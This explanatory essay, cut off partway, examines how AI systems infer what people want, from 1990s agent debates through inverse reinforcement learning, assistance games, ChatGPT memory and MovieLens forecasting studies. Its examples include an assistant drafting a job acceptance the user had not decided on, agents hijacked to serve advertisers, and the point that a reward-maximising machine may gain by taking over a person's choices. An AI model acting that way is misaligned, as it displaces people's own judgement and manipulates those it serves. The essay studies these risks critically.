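# Keeping human judgement in control when machines infer what people want

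## What is the concern when a machine infers what people want?

Many computer systems act on a guess about what their users want. A streaming service picks the next film based on what a viewer has watched, an email program suggests a reply before the recipient has typed a word, and an AI assistant with access to someone's files can carry out a long task from a short request. An *inferred intention* is what such a system concludes a person wants or means to do, using evidence beyond the person's explicit statement. Inference saves people a great deal of work, but since the 1990s critics have worried that it also takes over the task of working out what they want, which people ought to do for themselves.

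Suppose a woman has a week to answer a job offer in another city. Her assistant, a program that can read her mail and calendar, finds complaints to a friend about her present job, an enquiry to a letting agent, and two free weeks next month. It infers that she wants to accept and drafts an acceptance letter, ready to send, although she has not decided.

### Four things that can go wrong

The inference may be false. Perhaps she wrote to the letting agent only to learn whether she could afford the move, and perhaps she complains about work every spring. Any predictor sometimes makes such mistakes, and better evidence makes them rarer. If she already knows what she wants, she will also catch the mistake and will only have to delete a letter.

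A machine's inference about what someone wants may be correct and still come too early. Suppose that after a visit to the city and a few long talks with her partner, she would have accepted. The letter then matches the decision she would have made, but she has not done the thinking, and with the letter in front of her she may never do it. *Sense-making* is the process by which a person or group works out what a situation means to them and what they want in it. *Displacement* occurs when a system's inference replaces sense-making. Accuracy does not prevent displacement, and an assistant that is nearly always right gives her less reason to stop and think than one that often gets things wrong.

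The letter may change what she wants. She might be undecided when she starts reading, then come to a confident paragraph about how much she looks forward to the new role and find that she does. Anyone who checks the inference a week later will judge it correct, even though the letter helped make it true. Much of the evidence on how often predictions change what people want comes from recommender systems, which rank films, posts or products for each user.

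Or the letter may serve someone else, such as a recruiter who pays the assistant's maker for every acceptance. In *Agents of Alienation*, a 1990s essay against programs that act for their users, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier predicted that advertising would become the art of controlling such programs by bribery or hacking. In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece for Wired, he described a softer method, in which firms that learn how the programs work could attract them as flowers attract bees, while ordinary people without that knowledge would become invisible to the programs.

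These problems can occur together, but fixing one may not help with another. Better data about the woman makes a false inference less likely, but it doesn't protect her from the recruiter, who would presumably pay more for an assistant that accurately infers what she wants.

### Preferring, intending and planning

A *preference* is a ranking of options by how much a person likes them, whether or not she has decided anything. The woman may prefer the new salary to the old one and her present colleagues to strangers. An *intention* is a commitment that settles what she will do and guides her further planning. Her mail contains plenty of evidence about her preferences, but the letter of acceptance expresses an intention.

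Philosophers disagree about how far intentions differ from desires. On one view, an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs, so that to intend to fly home on Sunday is to want to be home and to believe that the flight will get one there. If that were so, an assistant with a complete record of the woman's desires and beliefs could infer her intention from it. The philosopher Michael Bratman rejects this view in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He argues that people form intentions ahead of time because they will not always have time to deliberate, and because they must coordinate with others and with their own later selves. An intention therefore shapes further planning in a way that a desire does not. Bratman gives the example of his plan to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He must then work out how to get to the airport, and his other plans limit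 the options. The afternoon limousine clashes with a meeting with an old friend, so he weighs speed against cost only for the cab and the bus.

People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. Bratman even says it can be reasonable to act on an intention they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it, because reconsidering takes time and disrupts other plans that depend on that intention.

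That stability is why the timing of the letter matters. Once the woman treats the acceptance as her decision, she starts working out when to give notice and where to live, and stops considering whether to stay. She gives up her flat, and her partner starts to look for work. A doubt that would have mattered a great deal a week earlier now has to outweigh the trouble of undoing all this. Bratman's defence of not reconsidering assumes that the person had good reason to form the intention. If she took the intention from a draft, the habit that normally preserves her earlier reasoning instead commits her to a conclusion she never examined.

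Intentions are also partial. People settle on an end and leave the means for later, as the plan to fly home at first left out the cab. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) took this idea much further. She was studying a photocopier at Xerox whose built-in help system assumed that a user's actions carry out a plan, which the machine only has to recognise. She challenged that assumption by comparing two navigators. The European navigator charts a course and keeps to it throughout the voyage. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by wind, waves and stars as he meets them. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. In her view, human action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, and a plan is a resource for action but does not determine it. She compares a plan to a map, which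 helps travellers only because they can also look at the terrain.

Bratman and Suchman disagree about how far plans control what people do. Bratman thinks a plan controls conduct, so someone who plans to take a cab at six will normally try to take one then. Suchman thinks that explaining sensible action by a plan merely restates the problem. But both hold that a plan leaves much unsettled until circumstances fill in the details. Suchman adds that people often do not know what outcome they want until they come across it, and afterwards describe it as what they had been after all along. If the woman with the job offer is like that, her mail contains no hidden aim for the assistant to find.

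Her own reaction to the letter is not a reliable check either. Suchman retells an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, unaware that he was answering at random. The students found coherent advice in the replies. When two replies clashed, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. People who can make sense of random answers can surely do the same with a fluent letter, so the woman's feeling that the draft "gets her right" is weak evidence that it reports anything she had already concluded.

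### Three ways for an aim to be incomplete

Whether an inference about what someone wants can be right at all depends on what is missing from their aim. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, distinguishes three cases.

Sometimes any reasonable answer will do. A user of one system in the review asks by voice for a new sound in an audio scene without specifying its volume. The system picks a default, and the user changes it if she minds. Ram and colleagues call this kind of aim *underconstrained*. The choice between "Dear Ms Ortega" and "Dear Maria" in the job letter is probably similar.

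An aim is *underexpressed* when the person has a specific answer but has not conveyed it. Ram and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants an alert when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent may know exactly what counts as mischief but be unable to put the criteria into words. The woman might have decided that she will not start before September if she goes, but not told the assistant.

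An aim is *indeterminate* when there is not yet an answer to what a person wants, even though they are not indifferent. For example, a designer early in a project arranges sketches on a canvas to work out what she wants. If shown alternatives, she would accept some and reject others, forming her standard as she chose. The woman deciding whether to take the job faces the same kind of question.

The last two cases differ in whether she already has an answer for the assistant to infer. Her September resolution is a fact about her, and evidence such as her daughter's school calendar or a remark to her sister can point to it. The assistant can get the date right or wrong, and when she corrects it, she reports something that was true before she saw the draft. There is no such fact about the decision itself, so if the assistant produces an answer and she adopts it, that answer came from the assistant.

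The assistant could perhaps predict the answer she would reach if left to think, but she would still not have made the decision, just as a correct forecast of an election does not elect anyone. Her answer may also depend on which friend she talks to first, whether it rains on the day she visits, or whether she has already read an acceptance letter in her own name. In that case she might reach any of several answers, and the forecast picks one of them.

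In practice, the three cases can look identical from outside. The woman's mail contains nothing about how to address the letter, the start date or the decision, and the omissions alone don't show which case each belongs to. A follow-up question does not always help. Asking "Would you like to start in September?" draws out her answer if she already has one, but may suggest one to her if she doesn't.

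If a machine supplied a person's answer, this becomes clear when somebody asks her for her reasons. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally have *practical knowledge*: they know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney apply this idea to a man who draws a robot and lets an AI tool render its arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can say only that the software did it. A woman who sends the drafted letter may be in the same position about her own career. She can list reasons, but she has to look them up in the letter. Zhang and Varshney also argue that only a conscious partner can restore what is lost, because a person can exchange reasons only with such a partner. That claim is much more contestable, and the concern about the letter does not depend on it.

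### The dispute over agents in the 1990s

The argument over such systems took shape when researchers began to build *agents*, programs that run continuously and act on a user's behalf. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Laboratory, described one prototype for handling email and another for scheduling meetings. The program recorded each situation together with what the user did in it, such as the sender and subject of a message and the folder she moved it to. When a new message arrived, the program found the few stored cases most like it, predicted an action from them and computed a confidence level for the prediction. It suggested the action if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, but if its confidence was also above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and logged the action for her to inspect. The user set both thresholds for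 each action, so she could require more confidence where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

*Imitation of preferences* means choosing for someone by reproducing the pattern of their past choices or statements. Maes and Kozierok gave two conditions for it to work. The task must involve a lot of repetition, or the program has no regularities to learn from, and the repeated behaviour must differ between users, or fixed rules might do better. Filing mail meets both conditions. Moving to another city for a job fails the first, because most people do it a handful of times at most.

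Lanier thought the whole idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". His main argument runs in five steps:

1. A person defers to a program because its makers present it as smart and autonomous.
2. She starts to think of the program as something like a person.
3. By the same comparison, she starts to think of herself as something like the program.
4. The program consists of somebody's ideas, in the form of categories and procedures, and she begins to keep within them without noticing what she has lost. In Lanier's phrase, "Music becomes MIDI", the digital format that stores a tune as discrete notes.
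5. An agent also contains a *user model*, a representation of the person that it uses to tailor what it does. Now the categories that confine her are categories of herself, and she drifts towards behaviour that fits them.

If Lanier is right, an agent may seem clever because its user has made herself simpler. If she comes to want what the agent expects her to want, its predictions will improve, but comparing them with her behaviour will not show whether the agent adapted to her or she adapted to it. Lanier made the same complaint about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human being. A machine may pass because it has become smarter or because the judge has become less discerning.

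His evidence was thin. He invited readers to watch owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, contort their note-taking to suit the machine, and he called the third step "unavoidable psychological algebra" without showing that it happens. His comparison with credit ratings is stronger because it doesn't depend on this psychology. People already arrange their lives to look good in crude databases because their access to loans depends on it.

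Lanier imagines a supporter of agents asking whether he would be satisfied if users could see their profile and edit what the agent does. "Of course that would satisfy me!" he replies. He adds that the program would then no longer be an agent, because a program that its user understands and takes responsibility for is a tool, even if its capabilities are exactly the same. So he objects to the hidden profile and the user's surrender to it. This is hard to reconcile with a principle he states later in the same essay, that nobody should ever believe a software model can represent a person, since no editor could satisfy that principle. Editing also has a limit. The woman can correct a line in her profile that reads "wants to start in June", but she can neither confirm nor correct one that reads "wants to accept the offer" until she has made up her mind.

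Maes gave her side in an interview with the online magazine Edge, after she and Lanier had debated on the website HotWired. She said that people can keep track of one thing at a time but have dozens to manage in daily life, so a program that notices the milk running out frees attention for better things. She compared a software agent to a travel agent, who knows something of a client's tastes but may not do the job as the client would have. Borrowing from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, she granted that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation, as the pocket calculator had been for mental arithmetic. She was happy to lose the skill of checking the fridge, but she objected to an agent choosing all of a reader's news articles, because the selection would narrow over time to a single type of story. She proposed an interface that leaves the newspaper whole and has the agent highlight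 what it predicts the reader will want.

Maes responded to the worry that agents would end up working for companies by saying that the profile must belong to the user. The interviewer suggested that this was naive. Maes pointed to a proposed standard, backed by Netscape, Microsoft and her own company Firefly, that would let people see what information a website asked for and refuse to give it.

Maes also argued with Ben Shneiderman, the leading advocate of *direct manipulation*, in which users operate visible controls themselves. At two conferences in 1997, they debated whether users should give up complete control of their software (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). A press release by the computing society ACM (1997) summarised his view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Maes and Kozierok had already accepted part of this view. They wrote that an agent that was highly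 autonomous from the first day would leave users feeling that they had lost control, and theirs was meant to earn trust gradually as it learned.

Lanier and Maes agreed more about design than their language suggests, since both wanted the user to see and control the profile. They disagreed about what people do with a program that works well enough. Lanier expected them to take the easiest course and stop looking, whereas Maes thought a good interface could keep them browsing. Neither offered an experiment to settle it. Highlighting, Maes's best device, suits a newspaper better than a decision. An assistant that highlighted every sign in the woman's mail that she wants to go would remove none of her mail, but it would still bias her choice.

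## How does a system infer what a person wants?

Maes and Kozierok built an email agent that compared each new message with earlier cases from the same user. This approach works when one person does the same thing many times. Other methods also draw on what other people did, on assumptions about how people choose, or on language models that can process almost anything a person writes or sees.

### Predicting one person from many

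*Collaborative filtering* predicts how a person will react to an item from the reactions of people with similar records. It needs no information about the item itself. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied it on MovieLens, a website where members rate films. They write a member's rating of a film as a sum:

rating = appeal of the film + generosity of the member + personal match + noise

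The film's appeal is the part of its rating that all members share, and the member's generosity is how high they tend to rate anything. A site can estimate both from averages. The personal match is harder to estimate because the member has not rated the film yet, so the site has to rely on other people's ratings.

An *item-neighbourhood* model predicts a member's rating of a film by finding other films whose ratings rise and fall with it across all members, then averaging this member's ratings of the closest ones. *Matrix factorisation* gives every member and every film a short list of numbers and adjusts them until their products reproduce the known ratings. Suppose the film's numbers are 0.9 and −0.2, and the member's are 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives a match of 0.62. If the film's appeal is 3.6 stars and the member usually rates 0.3 below average, the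 predicted rating is about 3.9. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for, so the first might track a taste for slow films or something that has no name.

The noise includes the viewer's mood, the company and the circumstances of the evening, none of which can be predicted. The method also misses anything that was not recorded as a rating. A member may love a director's early films without having rated any of them, or a friend may have raved about the film in question. A site could ask members directly, but when MovieLens did so from March 2023 to May 2024, using a homepage prompt about films that members said they had not seen, members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered.

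A *stated preference* is one that a person reports when asked. Where people won't answer, a platform can use *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from behaviour such as clicks, purchases or viewing time. A click is weaker evidence than a rating, since people also click by accident, out of boredom, or because something was at the top of the page. To infer wants from clicks, a system needs some theory of how people choose.

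### Working back from choices to goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, a score for each action in each situation, and a program learns behaviour that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that this can be more useful than copying the behaviour, because a machine that knows the goal may do better than the person and can act in situations where it never saw the person act.

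The machine lists candidate goals, works out how a person with each goal would behave, compares this with what the person did, and shifts probability towards the goals that fit. If it assumed that people always choose the best option, a single slip would rule out the true goal. Many systems therefore use a noisy-choice rule:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × utility of that choice)

The utility is how much an option is worth to the person, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. The person's behavior depends only on the product of β and utility, so someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can behave exactly like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

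Suppose a manager receives a long report and a one-page summary every week, and opens the summary three weeks in a row. The machine starts with two equally likely hypotheses, "prefers summaries" and "prefers reports". If β is 1 and the preferred document is worth 1 more than the other, a manager who prefers summaries opens the summary with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and one who prefers reports does so with probability 0.27. Each time he opens the summary, the odds in favour of "prefers summaries" grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. After three weeks they have grown by a factor of about 20, which gives "prefers summaries" a probability of 0.95.

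A third hypothesis is that he prefers reports but is rushed, so he opens the summary with the same probability of 0.73. Each of the three hypotheses starts with a probability of one third.

| Summaries opened | "Prefers summaries", two hypotheses | "Prefers summaries", three hypotheses | "Prefers reports but is rushed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

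The clicks still make it unlikely that the man prefers reports and has time to read them. After three clicks, the probability of that is 0.02. But the clicks can't show whether he likes summaries or is in a hurry, because each click multiplies the probabilities of both explanations by the same amount. The difference matters to anyone trying to help him, because he would want shorter documents if he likes summaries, but a free hour on Friday if he is in a hurry.

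The noisy-choice rule treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes tend to follow patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when someone repeats the same mistake, it skews the inference. A machine with only the first two hypotheses would mistake the manager's hurry for a preference and grow more certain of it with each further week.

### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

The example is one case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including haste, bias and forgetfulness. They then assume the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real system does. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof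 takes one line, because the planner can produce the behaviour whatever the reward.

Such a planner is absurd, but their main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, because each consists of the behaviour itself plus a few lines of code. One is that the manager wants nothing and just does what he does. Another is that he wants to do exactly what he does at every moment and never makes a mistake.

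A preference for simpler explanations also can't rule out the reverse of a sensible one, in which the manager dislikes everything he seems to like and is consistently bad at avoiding it. The two explanations differ by only two minus signs. In the click example, the reversed explanation is that the manager prefers reports and has a β of −1, which also gives a probability of 0.73 that he opens the summary.

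Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is and where. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a short program depends on the programming language. The problem of the reversed explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture.

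Yet people infer each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone. The researchers hope that a machine given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data. In the manager's case, the machine might assume that he is rushed only when his calendar is full, then watch what he does on free afternoons. If he opens the report on three of them, the probability of "prefers reports but is rushed" rises from 0.49 to 0.91. The machine could also ask him whether he was short of time, and assume that he knows and answers honestly.

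Someone could still say that he likes summaries and opens the report on free afternoons out of guilt. Most people would find that less likely, but that judgement is itself an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing with great confidence, and she calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and call because her cards are good. Or she may want his love, and call because his confidence makes her think he will win and feel flattered. Most observers could tell which by seeing how she plays when she knows his hand, but only because they already assume a good deal about how people pursue money and love.

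Machines may still infer well despite this result, but part of every such inference comes from whoever chose the assumptions. The woman with the job offer has complained about work for years and has stayed. She may be content and enjoy complaining, or she may want to leave but be afraid to. Her behaviour so far fits both explanations, and the assistant's makers help determine which one it initially considers more likely.

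### Helping while uncertain

A machine that is unsure of the goal can take that uncertainty into account when it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) formalises this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts with probabilities over possible reward functions, updates them based on what the person does, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

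This gives the person a reason to act informatively, as a cook slows down for an apprentice, and it can give the machine a reason to ask. Suppose that sending the manager the right document is worth 1, sending the wrong one is worth 0, and interrupting him with a question subtracts 0.1. With the two original hypotheses, sending the summary is worth 0.95 and asking is worth 0.9, so the machine sends the summary. If "rushed" is added to the hypotheses and the manager has a free afternoon ahead, sending the summary is worth only 0.49 and asking is still worth 0.9, so the machine asks.

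The clicks and the costs are the same in both cases. The machine asks the person only if its designers thought of the third hypothesis. An assistance game protects a person only from mistakes that the machine can represent as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

They also raise a problem that remains even when the machine has inferred the goal correctly. If the person pursues that goal badly, the machine can often earn more reward by taking over or by changing how the person behaves. The mathematics does not penalise this, and they concede that their framework does not yet capture "self-determination". Suppose the woman's reward function covers only where she ends up living and working. A machine that accepts the job for her then scores as well as one that leaves her to decide, and better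 if she might hesitate past the deadline.

### Writing a description of the user

Language models make it possible to work without a list of hypotheses drawn up in advance. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a *general user model*, a growing collection of plain-English statements about one person. It works in five steps:

1. Software on the user's computer takes screenshots as she types and clicks, and a model that can read images turns them into text.
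2. A filter blocks material that she would probably not want recorded, such as a banking password.
3. A language model explains what the activity suggests and writes statements about her. It gives each one a confidence from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how fast it will go out of date. "Is eating ice cream" expires sooner than "is a PhD student".
4. A search finds stored statements on the same subject, and the language model labels them as identical, similar or unrelated.
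5. The language model rewrites the old statements in the light of the new ones and raises or lowers the confidence.

When a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system infers "is invited to friend's wedding" with full confidence and "needs to buy or rent a suit" with a confidence of 0.4 after rescaling. It gets these scores by prompting a language model to write down a number, rather than from a formula like the noisy-choice rule. Shaikh and colleagues found that such written scores were better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities.

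In one example, the user is a PhD student, the lead author of the paper. The system had stored the statement that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. After it recorded the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it combined the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence from 6 to 10.

The combined statement goes beyond the observations. "Distracted" implies that the student wanted to write but fell short. But the system also stated that the user enjoys eating ice cream more than the PhD, and if so, the recipes were not a lapse. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in everyday English. The language model presumably fills the gap with assumptions from the human writing it was trained on. These will often help, because people use the same assumptions to understand each other, but a word like "distracted"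 includes them without marking them as assumptions.

The evidence can also mislead. In a test on email, one participant found that the system had drawn a fairly confident statement about their interests from a phishing message.

Commercial assistants now keep similar descriptions, called *memory*. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes, saved mostly when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 version, a background process now builds the memory from many past chats. It picks up preferences that users don't state directly, so someone who mentions living near San Francisco gets local suggestions. It also updates what it has stored, for example by changing a trip planned for July to a trip taken in July. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the sources can include files and a connected Gmail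 account, depending on the user's plan and region.

Even in the older list, the system added most entries without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 users who had donated their ChatGPT records. They found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of the entries, and that 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over major career decisions. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that the system started 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates without a command. Most of the entries that Dash and colleagues checked were based on something the user had written, but the system selected which remarks to keep and how to phrase them.

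A system can infer what a person wants from a passing remark. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had a simulated user mention being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms, in chats about things like a dinner menu or a parking form. Five models then wrote their own notes for later use, recording the remark in 78% to 100% of the episodes, depending on the model. One model's note also included an instruction to "use gentle, reassuring language", which the user had not requested.

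Designers differ on whether a system's own conclusions belong in its memory. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a comparison of AI companions and assistants, describes a system, GAIA, that accepts what the user says as evidence but excludes what the assistant says, so that the assistant's guesses are not later treated as facts. Without such a rule, a system could count its own earlier guess as confirmation and become more confident without learning anything. Shaikh and colleagues guard against this in part by keeping the original observations attached to each statement.

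### Building a digital twin

A *digital twin* is a model built to answer or choose as a particular person would. The simplest kind is a general language model whose prompt contains a record of the person, such as an interview or survey answers, and an instruction to reply as that person.

Another approach is to train a model on the person's behaviour. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, did something close to this with LongNAP, a system that predicts what someone will do next on a phone. They collected screenshots from 20 people for a month, used a model to label more than 360,000 actions in them, and trained a separate predictor for each person. The predictor reasons about what the person is doing, retrieves its own reasoning from similar moments in the past, and then predicts the next few actions. Another language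 model scores how similar the prediction is to what the person did next, which is already in the record, so the person never has to answer a question. Training reinforces the reasoning that led to high scores. About one in six predictions came reasonably close to what the person did.

Their simplest example is a person who has just snoozed an alarm three times. A model might plausibly predict that the person will snooze it again, dismiss it and open the phone. It can do this without inferring whether the person wants to get up, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not affect the prediction. The difficulty returns when an assistant uses the prediction to help. The assistant should silence the alarm if the person wants to sleep and make it louder if the person wants to get up, but it cannot tell which they want from even a perfect forecast of the fourth snooze.

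### A target to be found

All these methods assume that what a person wants already exists for the machine to find. In collaborative filtering it is the rating she will give, and in inverse reinforcement learning it is her reward function. In an assistance game the machine is uncertain about the goal, but the person knows it from the start. Language models can describe people more loosely, but the systems built around them often require them to name a goal. *Deep Personalization* (2026), which describes a proactive desktop assistant, includes a prompt that tells a model to report the user's immediate goal from a series of screenshots. The model can report one goal, or a list if there are clearly several, but the prompt doesn't cover a user who has not settled on one.

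The assumption that a user has a complete aim used to be safer. Ram and colleagues point out that older systems matched a user's actions against a fixed set of plans, so a gap in the evidence meant only that the system had not yet recognised the user's plan. Users of current assistants can ask for almost anything, and in many cases they have no complete aim for the system to recognise.

The manager with the weekly report probably has a preference, but the woman with the job offer may not have a settled aim yet. A machine playing an assistance game might assign a probability of 0.5 each to "wants to accept" and "wants to decline". It would assign the same probabilities to a woman who decided last week and told nobody, so they don't distinguish someone who is undecided from someone whose decision the machine doesn't know.

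## Do systems know what people want better than they do?

Most recommenders predict things much smaller than a career decision, such as how much someone will enjoy a film. The viewer can rate the film after watching it, even though she may not know beforehand how much she will enjoy it. Researchers can then check whether a machine's forecast was closer to her rating than her own forecast or her partner's.

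### The case for the machine

Statistical rules have a long record of matching or beating human judgement. Chen and colleagues review this record before reporting their own MovieLens study. A meta-analysis from 2000 found that mechanical prediction was typically at least as accurate as clinicians' judgement. Models built from people's Facebook Likes judged their personalities more accurately than friends, family and spouses did. On MovieLens, collaborative filtering predicted members' ratings better on average than other active members did from the same profiles.

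Humour looks like a fairer test for people, since friends and couples spend years learning what makes each other laugh. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared recommender systems with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to the blog post *It's No Joke*. The systems beat strangers, friends and family. More years together may not help either. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) had 58 younger and 20 older couples predict each other's preferences. The couples generally did better than chance, but those who had been together longer made less accurate predictions.

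In all these studies, people were predicting what someone else would like. People can consult their own tastes when predicting what they themselves will enjoy, but psychologists have found that they still make systematic mistakes. They misjudge how repeated exposure will change their liking for something, and they overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to events.

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked female undergraduates to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, some of the women saw the man's profile and photograph, while others saw only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. After making her forecast, each woman received the information she had missed, so they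 all knew the same things before the date. Relying on the other woman's report halved the error in their forecasts. A second experiment, in which 88 people predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, gave the same result. Participants in both experiments had expected information about the event to be a better guide than another person's report.

In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert says that you learn more from someone else's enjoyment of an experience than from anything you could know about the experience itself. This claim is broader than the experiments support. The speed-dating result comes from 25 women, who knew the man only from a profile and a photograph. A film fan usually knows much more than that about a film she has not seen.

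Still, collaborative filtering applies the same idea on a large scale, as Chen and colleagues point out. If other people's reactions are the best guide to a person's own, asking her how she expects to react should add little.

### MovieLens members against the recommender

Chen and colleagues tested this with the answers to the MovieLens homepage prompt. Members who had not seen a film could say how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were. They made 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. Half of these ratings came after 58 days or more. The researchers excluded earlier ratings because most came within half an hour of the member answering "not seen", too soon to have watched a feature film.

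They compared each forecast with MovieLens's own predicted rating and with predictions from recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings, including all the member's ratings up to that moment. They also built a model that combined all the machine forecasts with facts such as the film's age and genres, and learned from other members' results how much weight to give each.

| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Two films in the right order |
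|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasts and ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The members clearly beat every machine on both correlation and average error. Their advantage came partly from knowing something about their personal match with a film that their ratings had not revealed. A film's average rating reflects how good it is, and a member's average reflects how generously they rate. After the researchers subtracted what these averages would predict, the member's forecast still had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained of the rating, compared with at most 0.47 for a machine.

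Adding the member's forecast to all the machine information cut the prediction's mean squared error by 26%, but a prediction that already used the forecast did not detectably improve when the machine information was added. The researchers also tried replacing the forecast with the member's earlier forecasts for other films, giving more weight to similar films, and found no detectable benefit. Apparently, a platform can't stop asking for forecasts once it has learned how a member's earlier expectations differed from its predictions.

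Chen and colleagues checked whether members were rating films to be consistent with their own earlier forecasts. They used 238 cases in which a member reported a film as unseen although they had rated it at least a month before, and typically about four years before. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings, which they could not have influenced. Some of these members may have half remembered the film, which would make their forecasts look better than they were. But the correlation in the main sample also held up when the researchers required a month between forecast and rating, whereas the effect of wanting to be consistent should fade over time.

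Members also did not simply repeat the number MovieLens displayed. Their forecasts matched it to the nearest half star 14.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% when the researchers randomly paired each member's forecasts with predictions for other films.

Selection bias is harder to rule out. Only about 2% of the forecasts led to a usable rating, and people watch what they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. Every forecaster was tested on the same 551 cases, and the members kept their lead when the researchers reweighted those cases to resemble a broader set of forecasts. That correction works only if the recorded variables account for which films people rated.

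### Where the machines keep up

A recommender can be useful without predicting a member's exact ratings, as long as it ranks the films she will like above the ones she won't. Members ranked films more accurately than MovieLens's own predictions did, but the trained recommenders were only 5 to 8 percentage points behind the members, a gap that could be due to chance. The comparison also can't show that people and machines rank films equally well, because it includes only the 77 members who later gave different ratings to at least two films.

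The algorithms did as well as the members or better on films that members had rated years earlier and forgotten. Matrix factorisation's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the old ratings and the item-neighbourhood model's 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the members' own. These were mostly popular older films, and the members were among the site's heaviest users, with about 1,900 ratings each. The members did better than matrix factorisation where data were scarce. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the later ratings, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorisation.

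The machines' accuracy also depends on how recent their data are. When Chen and colleagues withheld each member's ratings from the current month, the correlation for matrix factorisation fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The study tested standard recommenders, not newer systems built on language models, which might narrow the gap.

The members' knowledge is mostly unavailable, since they ignored nearly all the prompts. Those who answered were film enthusiasts using a site made for them. Chen and colleagues recommend asking people about the particular films they are choosing between, as they choose. They see little value in asking how sure people are, because that added little to the prediction and the surest members were somewhat overoptimistic.

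### Do digital twins know more?

A digital twin can draw on a much fuller record of a person than the ratings a film site mainly relies on. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then prompted a language model with each transcript and asked the resulting twin 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

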